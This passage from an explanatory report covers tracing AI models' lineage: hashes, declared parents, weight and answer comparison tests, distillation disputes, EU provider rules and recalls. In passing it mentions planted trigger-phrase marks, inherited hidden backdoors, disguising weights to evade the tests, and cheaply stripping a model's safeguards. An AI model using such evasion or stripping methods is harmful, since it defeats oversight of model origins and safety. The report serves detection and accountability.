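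But a data centre's past work is much easier to check than a smelter's. A verifier can repeat part of a computation years later if the developer has kept the snapshots, whereas an auditor can't smelt last year's ore again to check the paperwork. Storing 400 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month costs $96,000 a year. The 69-day run uses about 17 million chip-hours, which cost $33 million at $2 each. Even if the full snapshots were five times larger, storing them for five years, the period for which chip exporters must keep their records, would cost about $2.4 million, or 7% of the cost of the run.

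## Can model weights be traced to the model they came from?

An inspector who has two sets of weights can usually tell whether one was derived from the other by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Finding every descendant of a model is harder, because a strict comparison of weights could pick out ordinary descendants among millions of public models but would miss any that were disguised or heavily restructured. Comparing weights also cannot show whether a developer trained a new model on an older one's answers.

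### Exact copies

Someone who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so a registry of weights can't rely on owners noticing that something is missing, as they could with a stolen server. Copying is also very easy, since even a 200-billion-parameter model, at 400 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive.

A cryptographic hash can identify an exact copy of a model's weights. It is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. To check whether a company is running the published version of a model, an auditor can calculate the hash of the company's file and compare it with the developer's.

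But a hash can't be used to find a model's descendants, because changing a single weight slightly produces a completely different hash, which doesn't show how small the change was. Many users also convert a model's weights to less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper machines, and this changes the hash too.

A developer can sign the hash of a model file to prove that it released that exact file, much as a chip signs a random number in a location check. If everyone who modified a model signed a statement with the hash of the model they started from, the signatures would form a chain of custody back to the first developer. However, a signature proves only who made a statement and not whether it is true, so someone who wants to hide a model's parent can sign the new file and leave the parent out.

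### What developers declare

Most public information about which models descend from which comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models there and drew family trees from the parent models that developers had declared. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 declared descendants, and its tree spanned five generations.

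About 67% of the models had a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how the developer trained it and what its limits are. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child declared a different licence from its parent, often a looser one, which may sometimes have broken the parent's terms.

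*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field for naming a parent is optional and that nobody verifies it. The paper cites an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. The share with a missing record is lower, because developers trained some of those models from scratch and they have no parent to name.

Developers sometimes name the parent in the text of the card instead. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that searched the cards of derived models for model names. It found the correct parent in 54% of 2,055 test cases, about as good as a much more elaborate method that used the links between models. A simple text search could therefore fill some gaps, though it only recovers what the developer wrote.

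A more ambitious record, the AI bill of materials, lists a model's components, such as its training datasets and licences, in a format that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one from public information for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The records averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Only 39% named a training dataset. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description.

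The software may have caused some of the gaps, since the field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 records even though many model cards cover it. The parent model isn't among the fields that Erfan and colleagues report, so a record could score well and still not show where a model came from.

There is no agreement on what such a record must contain. G7 cybersecurity agencies have published 48 "minimum elements", but none is mandatory. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that without a shared minimum, customers struggle to ask for useful information and software makers don't know what to build. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for some AI systems, but not a bill of materials.

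None of these studies measured how often a declared parent is false, but it does happen. In 2024, outsiders showed that the developers of a model called Llama3-V had largely copied another model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that investigations like this have depended on someone with the right skills having free time.

### Comparing weights

A neural network consists of layers of units, and the developer gives each unit random starting values before training. Unit 57 in one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 57 in a model that someone else trained from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the units' values but normally keeps the units in the same order.

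*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this fact. For a given layer, the test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order. If one descends from the other, most units pair with the unit that has the same number in the other model. A layer has thousands of units, so this would practically never happen by chance.

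Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 pairs of related models. For each of these pairs, the p-value, which is the probability of so close a match between unrelated models, was below 10^-300. The p-values for unrelated pairs were consistent with chance. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test found no strong evidence that they were related. It therefore seems to detect descent rather than similar training.

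This version needs two models with the same architecture, and it can miss a descendant if someone deliberately rewrites the weights without changing the model's behaviour. A second version handles many such rewrites and can compare different architectures. It could show which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. But its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, and the evidence for them is that they behaved correctly on the 141 unrelated pairs the researchers tried.

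Neither version shows which model came first. Release dates usually settle the order, but not if a developer kept a model private for a long time. Two models that separately descend from a third will also count as related.

Bin Adil and Aamir have turned several published methods into a tool that anyone can run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. They tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents, and it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

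The tool can also estimate the proportions in merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several others. The published recipe for one merge was 36%, 34% and 30% of its three parents, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. Nobody could do this with a gold bar cast from the output of three mines. But the tool's user has to supply a list of possible parents, and if the true ones are missing, the percentages are misleading.

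Weight comparisons can also leave a dispute unresolved. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Correlations between unrelated models usually ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

### Comparing answers

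Many companies offer a model only through an online service and keep its weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for such models that needs only their answers.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then compares the first token of each answer. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 46% of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control model on 40%. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap that large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The tester concludes that the suspect and the possible parent are related if they agree more often than the suspect does with any control model, by a convincing margin.

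Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts made false positives more common. A longer test can detect weaker similarities, and some of those come from similar training data instead of descent.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. If the suspect is a medical model and all the controls are general ones, any other medical model will look like its parent. On the more varied of the two test sets, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real when the researchers used four random control models instead of 57. The models tested were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

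Researchers have published several alternatives this year. *Stemma* (2026) notes that a model's answers can change with how a company prompts, deploys or adapts it, and proposes comparing how models divide inputs into categories. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal activity associated with refusing a request, and reports high accuracy on 76 derived models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods don't control their error rates. Its method returns a short list of likely relatives that includes all the true ones with a set probability. In a trial with 50 candidates and two true relatives, the list was complete 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

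A developer can also plant a mark before releasing a model, for example by training it to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same reply, so false positives should be rare. A developer that shares weights with ten partners could put a different mark in each copy, which would be the closest equivalent to serialization. But training a model to carry a mark can make it slightly worse, and later fine-tuning can weaken the mark. This method also can't trace models already released without a mark.

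All these methods become less reliable when someone retrains a model heavily, changes its structure or disguises it. Structural changes can make a test fail even when the developer discloses them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had openly expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

### Searching two million models

A test that works well on a single suspect can fail badly as a search tool. Suppose that Hugging Face hosts two million models, that 1,000 of them descend from a faulty base model, and that a test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It will flag 950 true descendants and

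0.01 × 1,999,000 = 19,990

unrelated models. Fewer than one flag in 20 will be right. European pharmacists had a similar problem when nearly all their alarms were false.

| False positive rate | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,990 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 83% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 98% |

Researchers would have to try a test on about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error to show that its false positive rate is below 0.01%. Bin Adil and Aamir found no errors in 107 pairs, so the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, which would mean about 56,000 false flags. They acknowledge that their result only means "no errors at this scale".

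The output test's 90% to 95% figure doesn't apply to a search either. Most of the models in that trial were derived from one of the candidates, so there were few opportunities for a false positive. On a site where only one model in 2,000 is a descendant, most of the models flagged by the same test would be false positives.

The first version of Zhu and colleagues' test is the main exception. Because its p-values are exact, a user can set a threshold that unrelated models would pass by chance only once in a billion comparisons. Two million comparisons would then give 0.002 false positives on average, and all 69 related pairs would still have passed easily. But the search would still miss disguised descendants, and it couldn't compare models with different architectures.

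Starting with a smaller group also helps. If a company has 200 models in use and 10 of them descend from the faulty one, the test with a 1% error rate will flag about 9.5 descendants and 1.9 others. That is accurate enough to act on after checking the flagged models again.

How accurate the test must be depends on how its results are used. A mistaken safety warning takes a developer an afternoon to check, but a mistaken accusation of theft can ruin a company's reputation, so Bin Adil and Aamir set their tool to abstain in doubtful cases.

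### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student starts from its own random values, so its weights have no connection to the teacher's, whereas a bar cast from melted gold still contains the original metal. Zhu and colleagues define the two models as independent.

Comparing the models' answers might still provide a clue. But two models can resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same web pages, many of which now contain chatbot answers. A student model may also have had several teachers and not closely resemble any of them.

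The developer of the teacher model usually has better evidence in its account records, which show who requested millions of answers and when. Such records were at issue in September 2026, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the firms have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions and hide who was asking.

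China's Commerce Ministry said the accusation was groundless and had no legal basis. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the two sides disagree mainly about how the firms got access and how much they took.

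Account records can show that someone requested the answers. Linking that person to a particular firm takes more evidence, such as payment details, and the resellers make this harder. Even then, the records can't show that the firm trained a particular model on the answers. For that, an investigator would need the firm's training data, a witness, or a mark planted in the teacher's answers that later appeared in the student's.

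Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released later versions of its models, so the agencies may have used the names and dates loosely. The discrepancy is a reason to want the underlying records, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

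The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, a claim that is harder to establish than the distillation itself. If a firm collected 5 billion tokens and trained on 20 trillion, the distilled text would make up 0.025% of its data. But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot in the later stages of training, so the token count doesn't establish whether the effect was large or small. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

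### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so regulators need a rule for who counts as the provider after someone modifies the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For most models, that company's duties then cover only the modification.

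A modifier often doesn't know how much computation the original model took. In that case, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original poses a systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Very few modifications come close to the limit. For the 200-billion-parameter model that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 7,000 times less. Llemma, one of the models in Zhu and colleagues' study, went through more than one stage of additional training, which together amounted to 37.5% of the training of its ancestor, Llama 2. The test still recognised the relationship, so comparing weights can work even on a modification large enough to count as a new model under the EU's rule.

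The rule depends on how much computation a change takes, not on its effect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that someone could strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or less than 0.01% of the computation in the example above. Someone who did this would considerably change the model's risks without becoming its provider. The rule therefore spares thousands of hobbyists paperwork, but it also leaves most descendants with no provider of their own whom a regulator could ask about their origin.

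### Could a developer recall a faulty model?

If a developer discovered a serious fault in a model that thousands of others had built on, it would need to find the derived models and warn their users, as a drug company does with a bad batch.

Following the declared links would miss many later descendants. If 80% of developers name the model they started from, a warning sent along these links reaches 80% of the direct descendants but only 41% (0.8^4) of those four steps away. Comparing weights avoids this problem because the developer can check each model directly against the faulty one. At two minutes per model, 1,000 computers could check two million models in under three days. For models behind an online service, Nikolić and colleagues suggest collecting the faulty model's answers once and reusing them for every comparison.

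A descendant may not have the fault, since fine-tuning may have removed it. If the developer knows which prompts trigger the fault, testing each model with those prompts is simpler than tracing its ancestry. Descent matters more when nobody knows the trigger, as with a hidden backdoor. This also applies to distilled models, which can pick up a fault from the teacher's answers even though comparing weights would not link them to the teacher.

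Reaching the users is probably harder. Hugging Face could put a warning on each affected model's page, but people who have already downloaded the model may never return to it. Users who publish their code are easier to find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) linked 6,664 models to 28,516 applications, mainly by searching for the models' names in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A developer could use the same method to find whom to warn.

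Tracing a model this way would work less well if programmers had renamed it or left out where it came from. When a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only about 6% of the applications using it had kept the notice. This figure covers legal paperwork, not safety warnings, but it suggests that little information about a model is passed on to the products that use it.

Nobody outside a company can search its private software. The House committee and a second one spent seven months examining how US companies use Chinese models, with documents from firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They concluded that much of this use is hard to track and that replacing a model can take months. The committees want US companies to rely less on Chinese models, so they have some reason to stress the difficulty of tracking them, but the same technical difficulty applies to open models from any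 country.

Models behind an online service are much easier to recall than medicine. The company running the service can replace the model for every customer at once, without identifying them. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only ask them to stop using the model. A hospital that learns its model has a backdoor will probably want to replace it, but someone who chose a model because it lacked safeguards will keep it.
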